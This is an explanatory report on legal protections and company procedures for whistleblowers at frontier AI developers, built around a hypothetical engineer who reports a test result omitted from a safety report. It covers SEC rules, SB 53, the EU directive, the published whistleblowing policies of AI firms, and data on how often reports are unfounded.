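The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside technical experts. It protects only against trade secret claims, so the company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access to a secret. An engineer who opens the manager's private files to find out why the result disappeared could be liable for opening them, even if they show the files only to a lawyer.

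Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or point to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that person.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

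### Contracts that demand silence

An employee may fear breaking a contract more than revealing a trade secret. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

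The shoe retailer Foot Locker broke this rule with a contract that didn't forbid reporting. According to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), about 148 departing employees signed separation agreements between 2020 and 2024 that required them to give up any SEC award in order to receive severance pay. Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains that the clause was a violation even if the company never enforced it and it deterred no one. Foot Locker had removed the clause before the SEC contacted it, and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

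The penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement, which would matter little to a large AI developer. Enforcement has also slowed. The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Foot Locker's settlement was the first since January 2025, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

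In 2024, lawyers for the OpenAI insiders used the rule to argue in a letter to the SEC that the company's agreements were unlawful. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so a company can comply by adding a sentence that allows employees to contact the agency, while still demanding silence towards everyone else.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from adopting policies that stop employees from reporting violations to the government. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if no law has been broken.

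The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would stop an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues object that this would come too late for an employee who reads the contract, believes it, and never reports. They recommend adding a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, so that writing or keeping such a clause would itself be illegal.

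### Defamation

The manager could also sue the engineer for making a false statement that damaged the manager's reputation. Truth is a defence, and most US jurisdictions also recognise a qualified privilege. In California, this privilege protects a statement made without malice to someone who shares an interest in the subject, such as a board member or a compliance officer.

The engineer can lose the privilege by lying, by having no reasonable grounds for the claim, or by acting out of ill will. The privilege probably wouldn't cover posting the same accusation on social media, because most readers have no such shared interest. California gives stronger protection to reports made to government agencies, which generally applies even when the person reporting acts with malice. Since 2021, however, that protection has excluded knowingly or recklessly false reports of a crime to law enforcement.

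A privilege is a defence, so the manager can still file a lawsuit that costs the engineer time and money. In California, defendants can ask a judge to dismiss some weak lawsuits over speech at an early stage, and can recover their legal fees if the judge agrees. The engineer can lower the risk further by reporting that the result is missing instead of accusing the manager, because the engineer can use the logs to prove the omission but not the motive.

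### The European immunity clause

Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive combines several of these protections. A person who reports under the directive isn't liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal a breach. The immunity also covers lawsuits over defamation, copyright, data protection and trade secrets, and employers can't remove it by contract.

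The article also protects reporters from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. An engineer in an EU country who copied the relevant test log against company policy would have a good defence, but one who broke into a colleague's account would not. The immunity might also not cover sending an authority the whole archive when one file would be enough. The directive doesn't protect the editor from the consequences of their own part in a breach, and it doesn't cover dangers outside the areas of EU law it lists.

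### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities do forgive the reporter's own wrongdoing. Companies in a cartel secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, and they are often the only ones who can prove it. The US Justice Department grants leniency to only one company per cartel, and since 1993 a company that confesses before an investigation has begun gets it automatically if it meets the conditions. Its cooperating employees can escape prosecution too, and individuals can also apply for themselves. The European Commission gives the first company full immunity from fines and later ones smaller reductions.

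An invented example shows how this can make companies race to confess instead of waiting. Two companies belong to a cartel that will earn each of them another $3 million if nobody discovers it. There is a 20% chance that the authority will discover it without help and fine each company $10 million. If both stay silent, each can expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = $0.4 million, which is slightly better than the $0 it would get by confessing.

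Now suppose the other company will confess with probability *q*. Silence is then worth 0.4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*. Confessing is worth −5*q*, because if both confess, each has an even chance of being second and paying the fine. Confessing is better when *q* is above about 7%.

In the stag hunt, the engineer needed to be 80% sure that the colleague would help, but in the cartel, a slight fear that the other company will confess is enough to make a company confess, because only the first to do so gets immunity.

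The Justice Department has tried a similar approach with individuals. In April 2024 its Criminal Division announced a pilot programme that offers non-prosecution agreements to people who come forward with new information about certain corporate crimes they took part in. They must cooperate fully and give up their profits. The programme excludes chief executives, chief financial officers and the organisers of a scheme.

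Leniency would do little for the four employees. SB 53 fines the developer, not its staff, so the editor has more to fear from the company than from a prosecutor. Even if the editor did need immunity, a rule that rewarded only the first reporter would not help, because the engineer would already have reported. The editor would then have less reason to confirm the report.

### SEC awards and the 120-day rule

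The SEC pays for information, but reporting gives no immunity for the reporter's own offences. An award is 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else. A later whistleblower can still win an award by adding something material. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced four awards because the recipients had taken part in or profited from the misconduct.

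An award for being first could disadvantage people who tell their employer before the SEC, because a colleague might reach the agency in the meantime. The SEC therefore treats information as having arrived on the date of the internal report if the person used the company's whistleblower, legal or compliance procedures and sent the SEC the same information within 120 days, according to eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*.

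Suppose the omission misled investors. The engineer reports it to the compliance office on 1 March, and the colleague who checked the analysis goes to the SEC on 1 May. The engineer ranks ahead of the colleague if they write to the SEC by 29 June, and behind if they write later.

The reporter can also get credit for what the company's own investigation finds. On 24 May 2019 the SEC announced the first award under this provision, worth more than $4.5 million. The whistleblower had tipped off the company anonymously, then sent the same information to the SEC within 120 days (SEC, 2019). The company investigated and reported the allegations to the SEC, which opened its own investigation.

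The engineer has to prove when they made the internal report, so they should keep a dated copy. A conversation with the manager may not count as using the company's procedures. The rule doesn't extend Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation. If the company fired the engineer on 1 April, before the engineer had written to the SEC, the engineer could still keep their place for an award, but that protection wouldn't cover the firing.

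Telling a journalist doesn't preserve an insider's claim to have reported first. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but approached the SEC only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

Company officers and compliance staff usually can't claim awards for what they learn through the company's reporting process, so a director who hears the engineer's concern usually can't win an award by taking it to the SEC first. Officers and compliance staff can become eligible 120 days after they raise the matter with senior people inside the company. In March 2020, the SEC awarded $450,000 to an employee with compliance duties who had reported internally and then waited 120 days (SEC, 2020).

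Colleagues can also avoid racing each other by applying together. In fiscal year 2025, a group of employees who jointly exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project shared more than $4.5 million. The engineer and the colleague could do the same, although the company's lawyers would point out that both witnesses stood to gain financially.

### A race between the employee and the company

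The Justice Department's awards programme, which began in 2024, lets people who were not involved in a crime receive part of the money the government recovers if their information is new to the department. If a company reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets the other conditions, the department will presume that it should not prosecute the company, even if the employee who complained reported to the department first.

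Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that this encourages both sides to hurry and makes employees more likely to go to the department without telling their employer. The department's guidance reduces this risk by also letting an employee who reports internally keep their place for 120 days. The deadline may even help the engineer, because it gives the company a reason to investigate a lone report quickly instead of waiting for a second.

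### Do rewards and leniency bring earlier reports?

The evidence comes from outside the AI industry and rarely measures how long the first reporter waited. In 2009 the economist Nathan Miller published a study of 20 years of US cartel prosecutions, spanning the 1993 change to the leniency program. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred the effect from the pattern of discoveries. He estimated that leniency raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which companies formed them by 59%.

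If the chance of detection rose from 10% a year to about 16%, the average cartel would last about six years before discovery instead of ten. But the estimated increase in detection depends on Miller's model, and other changes in enforcement during those years may have contributed to it.

In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought to light 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often pays people who expose fraud against the government, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, so these rewards may not explain the whole gap. The comparison also doesn't show whether employees in health care reported sooner.

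In a 2020 laboratory study by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, participants who played employees were more likely to report lawbreaking when they could earn a reward, and the reward did not substantially weaken their other motives.

A reward helps a first reporter only if they expect to get it. If a supported report in the stag hunt example always brought the engineer an award worth 10, the required chance of support would fall from 80% to 8 / (2 + 10 + 8), or 40%. If only one supported report in ten brought the award, the required chance would fall only to about 73%.

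Awards are rare. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC gave 65 people awards totaling more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). It received about 26,000 tips that year, or about 400 for every award, though most of the awards probably related to older tips. The agency also brought only 348 enforcement actions, the fewest since 1991 (The Straits Times, *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration*, 2026), and fewer successful cases will mean fewer awards.

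### Weak claims and neglected hotlines

Critics worry that rewards attract people with weak claims. Tips to the SEC rose from 12,322 in fiscal year 2022 to about 27,000 in 2025, but two people sent a large share of them. Without their tips, the total was about 11,400 in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025.

The real increase in tips therefore came in 2025, while awards were falling. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) puts awards at about $600 million in 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The size of recent awards doesn't seem to have driven the number of tips. In Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026), lawyers for whistleblowers said AI was causing a surge of tips, some of which might eventually lead to "compelling" cases.

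A person who makes a false claim is unlikely to receive an award, because the SEC pays only after a successful case. It can also ban people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it banned five in fiscal year 2025. But the SEC still has to pick out an honest first reporter's tip from thousands of poor ones.

The other objection is that rewards draw reports away from a company's own channels. When the SEC wrote its rules, many of the more than 240 comment letters listed in the Federal Register (2011) addressed this concern. The SEC responded in part with the 120-day rule, and it can also increase an award for someone who reported internally. Most insiders who won awards had told their employer or believed it already knew, which suggests that the reward did not stop them. We can't tell from the winners alone how many other people skipped the internal report.

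Rewards can also tempt people to wait until the case is larger, since the award is a share of the money collected. The SEC discourages this by paying less to those who delay unreasonably, as it did with eight awards in fiscal year 2025.

### A danger that breaks no law

Most of these rules would fail an engineer who can point to a serious danger but to no violation.

| Rule | What it offers | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
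|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity | No trade secret liability for telling the government or a lawyer in confidence | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Freedom to contact the SEC despite a contract | No |
| California's SB 53 | Freedom for covered employees to report despite a contract | Only if it is catastrophic |
| Qualified privilege | A defence against a defamation claim | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Broad immunity for the report | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules |
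| Leniency | Freedom from prosecution or fines for one's own part | No |
| SEC and Justice Department awards | Money | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Protection from enforcement of a confidentiality agreement | Yes, if the company did not respond appropriately |

Under SB 53, a covered employee in California could report a catastrophic but lawful danger to the attorney general without breaking an enforceable contract. But the federal trade secret immunity would not clearly apply, because the report concerns no suspected violation. The employee could argue that state law authorised the disclosure, but the uncertainty is a good reason to see a lawyer first and leave out technical details that the attorney general doesn't need.

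Securities law may cover some safety concerns indirectly. Its fraud rules also apply to private companies that sell shares, so leaving out a dangerous test result could be a violation if it misled investors. In February 2025 the SEC created a unit whose targets include AI fraud, but according to Debevoise, by March 2026 the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman.

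Paying the first person to report a lawful danger would be harder, because there is no fine to fund the reward. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers who suffer retaliation receive their unvested shares early. This incentive could avoid the problem because the employer would provide the money, so payment would not depend on a regulator winning a case. But it would reach only people the company had already punished.

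## What should a company do with a single report it cannot yet confirm?

Suppose the engineer reports the missing test result to the company's compliance office. Nobody else has said anything, and the developer plans to release the model in two weeks. Most of the useful steps the compliance officer can take fall between waiting for a second report and treating the manager as guilty.

### Which steps one report justifies

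A step can be worth taking even if the report is probably wrong, as long as it helps a lot when the report is right and costs little when it isn't. Let *B* be the benefit of the step if the report is true, *C* its cost if the report is untrue, and *P* the probability of wrongdoing. The expected benefit is *P* × *B* and the expected cost is (1 − *P*) × *C*. The benefit is larger when

*P* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

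The engineer's threshold in the stag hunt had the same form. *B* should be the benefit of the step minus its cost, since delaying a release loses money even when the report is true.

In Lee and Suen's model, one prompt report raised the probability of wrongdoing from 10% to about 22%. The table compares that figure with the threshold for each of five possible steps. The benefits and costs are invented and use the same arbitrary unit.

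| Step | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Worth taking at 22%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the test logs and drafts | 50 | 1 | 2% | Yes |
| Take the manager off the review of the next safety report | 20 | 3 | 13% | Yes |
| Delay the release by a week | 100 | 20 | 17% | Yes |
| Delay the release by three months | 150 | 150 | 50% | No |
| Suspend the manager | 20 | 60 | 75% | No |

Preserving the logs meets its threshold so easily that a company should do it for almost any report that points to a record. The week's delay is a closer call. If its downside were rated 30 instead of 20, the threshold would be 23% and the company should not delay on the report alone. Suspension falls far short of its threshold, and would still fall short at the 37% that the model gave when several people could confirm the same event.

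The steps also depend on different facts. Suspending the manager makes sense only if the manager did something wrong. The probability of that is likely below 22%, because the 22% includes cases in which a more senior executive ordered the omission. A delay makes sense if the model is dangerous and the company has overlooked the danger. The probability of that may be above 22%, because the company could have overlooked the danger through an honest mistake.

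In Lee and Suen's model, punishing people after a single report makes such reports weaker evidence. But someone with a grudge gains very little from a quiet check of the test logs. A company can therefore take low-effort steps like this after one report and reserve punishment for corroborated cases.

### From intake to interviews

The person who receives the report should have had no part in what it describes, which rules out the manager, anyone who approved the safety report, and anyone whose bonus depends on the release date. This rule is hard to follow at an AI developer, because judging a test takes expertise and the experts may all work with the manager. Debevoise advises companies to put people with AI expertise on the investigation team or give it access to consultants. An engineer from an unrelated team could read the log without learning who had complained.

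The officer should then rank the report against others by how much harm could follow and how soon, rather than by how many people complained. Suppose five employees have complained about an executive's expenses. Their complaint is 90% likely to be right and the loss would be $50,000, so the expected loss is $45,000. The engineer's report is only 22% likely to be right. But if one in ten such omissions led to a cyberattack costing $10 million, the expected loss would be $220,000, and the company has two weeks before the release to prevent it. The engineer's report should therefore come first, even though only one person made it.

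Vagueness is a poor reason to give a report the lowest priority. Debevoise warns that a single legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can cause trouble if nobody investigates it. An officer who can write back to the reporter should ask which test, document and date the report refers to before setting it aside.

Next, someone outside the team should copy the records before anyone under suspicion hears about the report. The copy should include the test logs, the drafts of the safety report, the review comments and the history of who changed each file. Copying the records for several recent safety reports takes little extra work, and it means a system administrator who notices the copying can't tell which one prompted it.

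The engineer is badly placed to preserve the log. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats taking documents outside the company's systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. Failing to keep records under a legal hold, an order not to delete them, is also misconduct. By issuing a hold, the company makes deleting the log misconduct, whatever the log contains.

Comparing the log with the published document can then provide much of the confirmation that a second reporter would. Consider 100 lone reports like the engineer's, of which 22 are true. Suppose that in 15 of the other 78, the result really is missing from the document, but for a good reason, such as a faulty script. In the remaining 63, the result is in the document or never existed. These numbers are invented too, except for the 22.

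1. The officer opens the log and the published report. If the result is missing, the case is one of 37, of which 22 are true, so the probability is 59%.
2. The officer reads the drafts and review comments. Suppose 12 of the 15 innocent teams wrote down their reason at the time, and 2 of the 22 guilty ones wrote down a false one. If there is no written reason, 20 of the 23 remaining cases are true, or 87%.

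After the first check, the report passes the 50% threshold for a three-month delay. After the second, it passes even the threshold for suspension, though no other employee has spoken up. The manager should still have a chance to answer first, because three of those 23 teams had a good reason that they failed to record.

The officer should review the documents before interviewing anyone, to know what to ask. If the officer questions only the four people who knew about the test, the manager will conclude that one of the other three complained. The officer could instead ask everyone who worked on the last three safety reports how they chose which results to include. If each report had a different team of four, the manager would then have eleven possible reporters to consider rather than three. The engineer should get the same interview as everyone else, since leaving them out would be a clue.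 Questions should be based on the documents and avoid the wording of the engineer's report.

This cover disappears once the officer has to ask the manager about the particular result. The officer should therefore secure the records and interview the others first. Debevoise recommends that investigators who know a reporter's identity keep it from everyone else, both to prevent retaliation and because knowing the name can bias what witnesses say. For example, the colleague who checked the analysis might slant an answer to help the engineer, or to avoid appearing to help.

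Interim steps should be easy to reverse. Taking the manager off the next safety report leaves their job and reputation mostly intact, and the company can present it as a rotation. Moving the engineer away from the manager, even as protection, punishes the engineer for reporting and reveals to the whole team who made the report.

### Feedback and reports that stay open

A reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is investigating the report carefully or has ignored it. Debevoise advises employers to answer promptly, because frustrated whistleblowers take their complaints outside, and to explain the competing considerations behind a decision where appropriate. The officer might write that the team left the result out because the script had failed, and attach the later run. An engineer who can read that run may accept the explanation, or may see that the run used a weaker version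 of the test. Either way, the company learns something it would have missed by writing only "we have reviewed your concern".

When records are missing, witnesses disagree and the officer can't tell whether a report is true, the company should label it unsubstantiated, which doesn't mean false. It should keep the report, because a later one may concern the same matter. In Lee and Suen's model, a late second report raised the probability of wrongdoing to 43%. A company that had discarded the first report would treat the second as a lone report and put the probability at about 22%.

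To make it possible to link later reports to this one, the officer should record the model, the document, the kind of concern, the date, and whether the reporter saw the problem or heard about it. If the editor complains a year later about something the engineer told them, the company has two reports but only one source. The company should limit access to the file and keep it separate from the manager's personnel record, because an unconfirmed accusation could damage the manager's career for years.

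AI developers have said little about this step. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) looked for a policy on how long a company keeps reports and investigation files, typically five to seven years, and gave all eight companies a score of zero.

### What the AI developers promise

Outsiders could not compare these companies' procedures until recently. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In summer 2025, AIWI and a coalition of more than 20 organisations began the Publish Your Policies campaign. They ask AI companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

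Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The following month, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. The campaign may have helped, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had already started the revision, and SB 53 also took effect that month.

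The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found no public whistleblower policy from Google DeepMind or xAI, though Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Meta has a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't access. When the institute asked xAI in 2025 why its policy was private, the company said the policy applies only to xAI employees (*Survey Responses*, 2025).

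For companies that publish little, the institute relied mostly on their answers to its survey. It scored each item from 0 to 10 and gave 0 where it had no information, so a zero may mean silence and not a bad rule. These are the July 2026 scores on the points that matter most to a first reporter:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting with two-way contact | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
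| Separate channel for reports about executives or directors | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within 7 days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for honest mistakes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Impartial person to receive reports | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent, expert investigators | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The first row, on anonymity, is hard to believe. OpenAI's policy describes a hotline, the Integrity Line, through which staff can report anonymously and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. In November 2025 the institute gave OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 for anonymity. It also lowered xAI's score from 5 to 0 while still using xAI's 2025 survey answers. A change in scoring or a mistake seems more likely than four companies closing their anonymous channels, particularly since SB 53 now requires large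 developers to have one.

OpenAI's compliance team may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations and may pass safety concerns to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives employees no way to report to either committee directly. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticises this and the lack of a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The institute's score of 10 therefore looks generous, unless it is based on OpenAI's survey answers.

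Meta is writing a procedure for AI risks that would ultimately send all reports to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee concerned about a decision by the Chief AI Officer would need another way to report it.

Only OpenAI has published firm deadlines. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

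These deadlines may not apply to the engineer's report. OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns", and the deadlines are part of the misconduct procedure. For safety concerns, the compliance team consults experts and tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but there is no deadline. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Its purpose is to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information.

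An engineer at OpenAI who wrote "the safety report leaves out a result and I think that's risky" would probably get the review. One who wrote "leaving out this result broke SB 53" would be alleging misconduct, because the policy's definition of misconduct includes breaking the law on AI testing. The policy lists failing to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules, as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of company policy on AI testing as misconduct. These categories overlap, and the engineer may not know whether an omission was intentional.

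All five companies score full marks for protecting mistaken reporters, and Meta's score has risen from 5 since November 2025. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It withdraws protection only from people who knowingly report false or misleading information. That wording would protect an engineer who misread a log in good faith.

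**Independent investigators.** OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report. But its security team may lead the investigation, and according to The Decoder, that team also looks for the sources of leaks. The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, so the final decision stays in the chain of command. AIWI finds it unclear how independent the compliance team is from the legal department and executives, and notes that a reporter has no right of appeal.

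AIWI made 13 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI's judgement and the institute's are not fully independent, because AIWI used data from the institute's index and the institute signed AIWI's campaign.

Neither assessment measures how companies behave. The institute says Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its reasonable scores. AIWI's doubt about whether employees can enforce such policies also remains, since most US technology workers' contracts let employers dismiss them at will.

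AIWI also advises insiders to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious internally, citing research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 whistleblowers go to their employer and 100 go elsewhere. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second suffer retaliation, internal whistleblowers make up 90% of the cases, but the risk is 5% for both groups.

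### What hotline data can show

No AI developer has published outcome data on its internal reporting channels, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from a firm that runs hotlines. Companies that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them.

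The two researchers gave figures for an earlier version of the study, covering over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. Over the following three years, the company with heavier use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

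Companies with more reports did not have more lawsuits, which would have been expected if reports simply tracked misconduct. So a hotline that gets few reports is a poor sign of a healthy company.

It is unclear whether the reports caused the difference. Stubben and Welch interpret the pattern as managers hearing about problems early and fixing them before anyone sues. But a well-run company might both encourage staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody read the hotline reports. The study offers some support for this alternative, since companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. Lawsuits might also lead companies to discourage written complaints that could later be used in court.

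The study had neither a randomised trial nor a staggered introduction of hotlines, either of which could separate these explanations. Welch (2020) nevertheless told security managers in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that a modest increase in reporting could save up to $8 million. The data support an association of that kind but do not show that getting more reports would save a company that money.

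The laboratory study *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) gives another reason for caution. It tested a reporting system in which the company punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly. It also raises the concern that a hotline can create a false impression of compliance at a company where misconduct is common.

Most of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied were unlike the engineer's. According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2019), about 55% concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 16% concerned business integrity. A manager can usually understand a harassment complaint without specialist help, but may need an expert to explain why an omitted test result matters.

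Stubben and Welch report in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. If managers upheld 40 of every 100 firsthand reports, they would uphold about 59 of every 100 secondhand ones.

That could mean secondhand reports are true more often, perhaps because people rarely pass on a petty complaint about somebody else. But managers decided which reports to uphold, so the figure also depends on whom they believe. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, ran experiments to explain it and found that managers trust firsthand reports less because they suspect the reporter of acting out of self-interest.

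An engineer who ran the test and reports it alone could be suspected of acting out of resentment, especially after a poor performance review or a quarrel with the manager. A compliance officer can guard against this suspicion by reading the test log before asking why the engineer complained. The engineer's motives can't change what the log contains, though they might matter if it were missing.

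## How often are reports unfounded, and what protects the accused?

The compliance officer may be unable to uphold the engineer's report for several reasons. The company may have deleted the log, so nobody can tell whether the result ever existed, and the report is unsubstantiated. The engineer may have overlooked an appendix that includes the result, which makes the report false but an honest mistake. Or the engineer may have invented the test to hurt the manager. Only the last is misconduct by the engineer, but statistics on workplace reports rarely separate these cases.

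An insider can also describe the facts correctly but accuse the wrong person. If a senior executive removed the result without telling the manager, the officer would uphold the report that the result was omitted, even though the manager had done nothing wrong.

### What hotline figures measure

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of the allegations they decided, down from 46% a year earlier. The median was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones, and neither figure has changed by more than one percentage point since 2023.

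NAVEX sells reporting hotlines and case management software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they produce useful reports. The sample includes only NAVEX customers that received at least ten reports (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*), so companies whose staff hardly ever report are missing.

These figures don't mean that 56% of reports are false, because each organisation classifies its own cases. NAVEX's definition of "unsubstantiated" covers reports that an investigation shows to be inaccurate, and the calculation leaves out cases with too little information to decide. But a tenth of organisations substantiated 8% or less, and another tenth substantiated 83% or more. That gap more likely reflects differences in what people report, how hard investigators look and how they label cases they can't settle than differences in how honest staff are.

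Substantiation rates also change faster than reporters' honesty plausibly could. Companies substantiated 61% of accounting and auditing reports in 2024 and 46% in 2025. The rate for reports about political activity rose from 16% in 2023 to 45% in 2024.

Reports of retaliation are substantiated least often, at 16%. A manager who punishes a reporter rarely writes down the reason, and the company decides the complaint even though it may be liable if it upholds it. We would expect a low rate even if most of these complaints were true.

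The gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports has innocent explanations too. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, so investigators could rarely question the others. People also tend to withhold their names when allegations are harder to prove. Only 7% of reports about imminent threats were anonymous, and companies substantiated 83% of all reports in that category. Among discrimination reports, 40% were anonymous and 32% were substantiated.

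The substantiation rate also depends on whether a company counts undecided cases. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, sets aside 40 for lack of information and substantiates 20 of the other 60. Its rate is 33%. If it labelled the 40 unsubstantiated instead, the rate would fall to 20% with no increase in deliberately false reports.

Official decisions are also a limited measure of how many reports are unfounded. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that the US Labor Department's safety agency, which handles many retaliation complaints, dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. A worker can lose such a case because the law didn't cover the report or the evidence was weak.

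Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, use the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decisions on whether harassment charges have merit. They point out that a charge found to lack merit may still describe real harassment that fell short of the legal standard. The agency also counts a charge as having merit if the employer settles, and an employer may settle an untrue charge to avoid the expense of fighting it.

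### Why estimates for sexual assault vary so widely

A 2006 review by the legal scholar Philip Rumney found published estimates of the share of sexual assault reports that are false ranging from 1.5% to 90%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies count as false.

In 2010, David Lisak and three colleagues published a study of 136 reports of sexual assault made to an American university over ten years. They classed eight of them, or 5.9%, as false because a thorough investigation had produced evidence that no assault took place. Another 61 cases did not proceed, for reasons such as weak evidence or a complainant who stopped cooperating. Counting those as false too would raise the figure to 51%.

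How the police treat complainants also affects the measured rate of false complaints. The sociologist Eugene Kanin reported in 1994 that 41% of 109 rape complaints in one American city were false, counting them as false because the complainants had said so themselves. But the police there asked complainants to take a lie detector test, and some may have withdrawn a true complaint to end the process. In a 2005 study for the British Home Office, the police had classed 8% of about 2,600 cases as false, but the figure fell to about 3% when the researchers applied the official criteria strictly.

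The low figures include only exposed lies. Some of Lisak's 61 unresolved cases may have been false too, so 5.9% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. None of these percentages applies to reports at an AI developer, where a false claim about a document is easier to disprove and an honest misreading of a test is more likely.

### An experiment in which the truth is known

Mechtenberg and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown truth by running a game at the University of Hamburg. Participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander with no decisions to make. Each round went as follows:

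1. The employer chose whether to break a rule, which gained 50 points and cost the bystander more.
2. The employee decided whether to report if the employer had broken the rule, and whether to report if the employer had not.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid 60 points.
4. The employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing.

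Half the employees were less productive than a replacement, so employers profited from dismissing them. The game had two versions, each with 120 participants. Employers could dismiss anyone in one version, but in the other they could not dismiss an employee who had reported, whether or not the report was true.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who report a real violation | 76% | 97% |
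| More productive employees who report a real violation | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who report when there was none | 23% | 81% |
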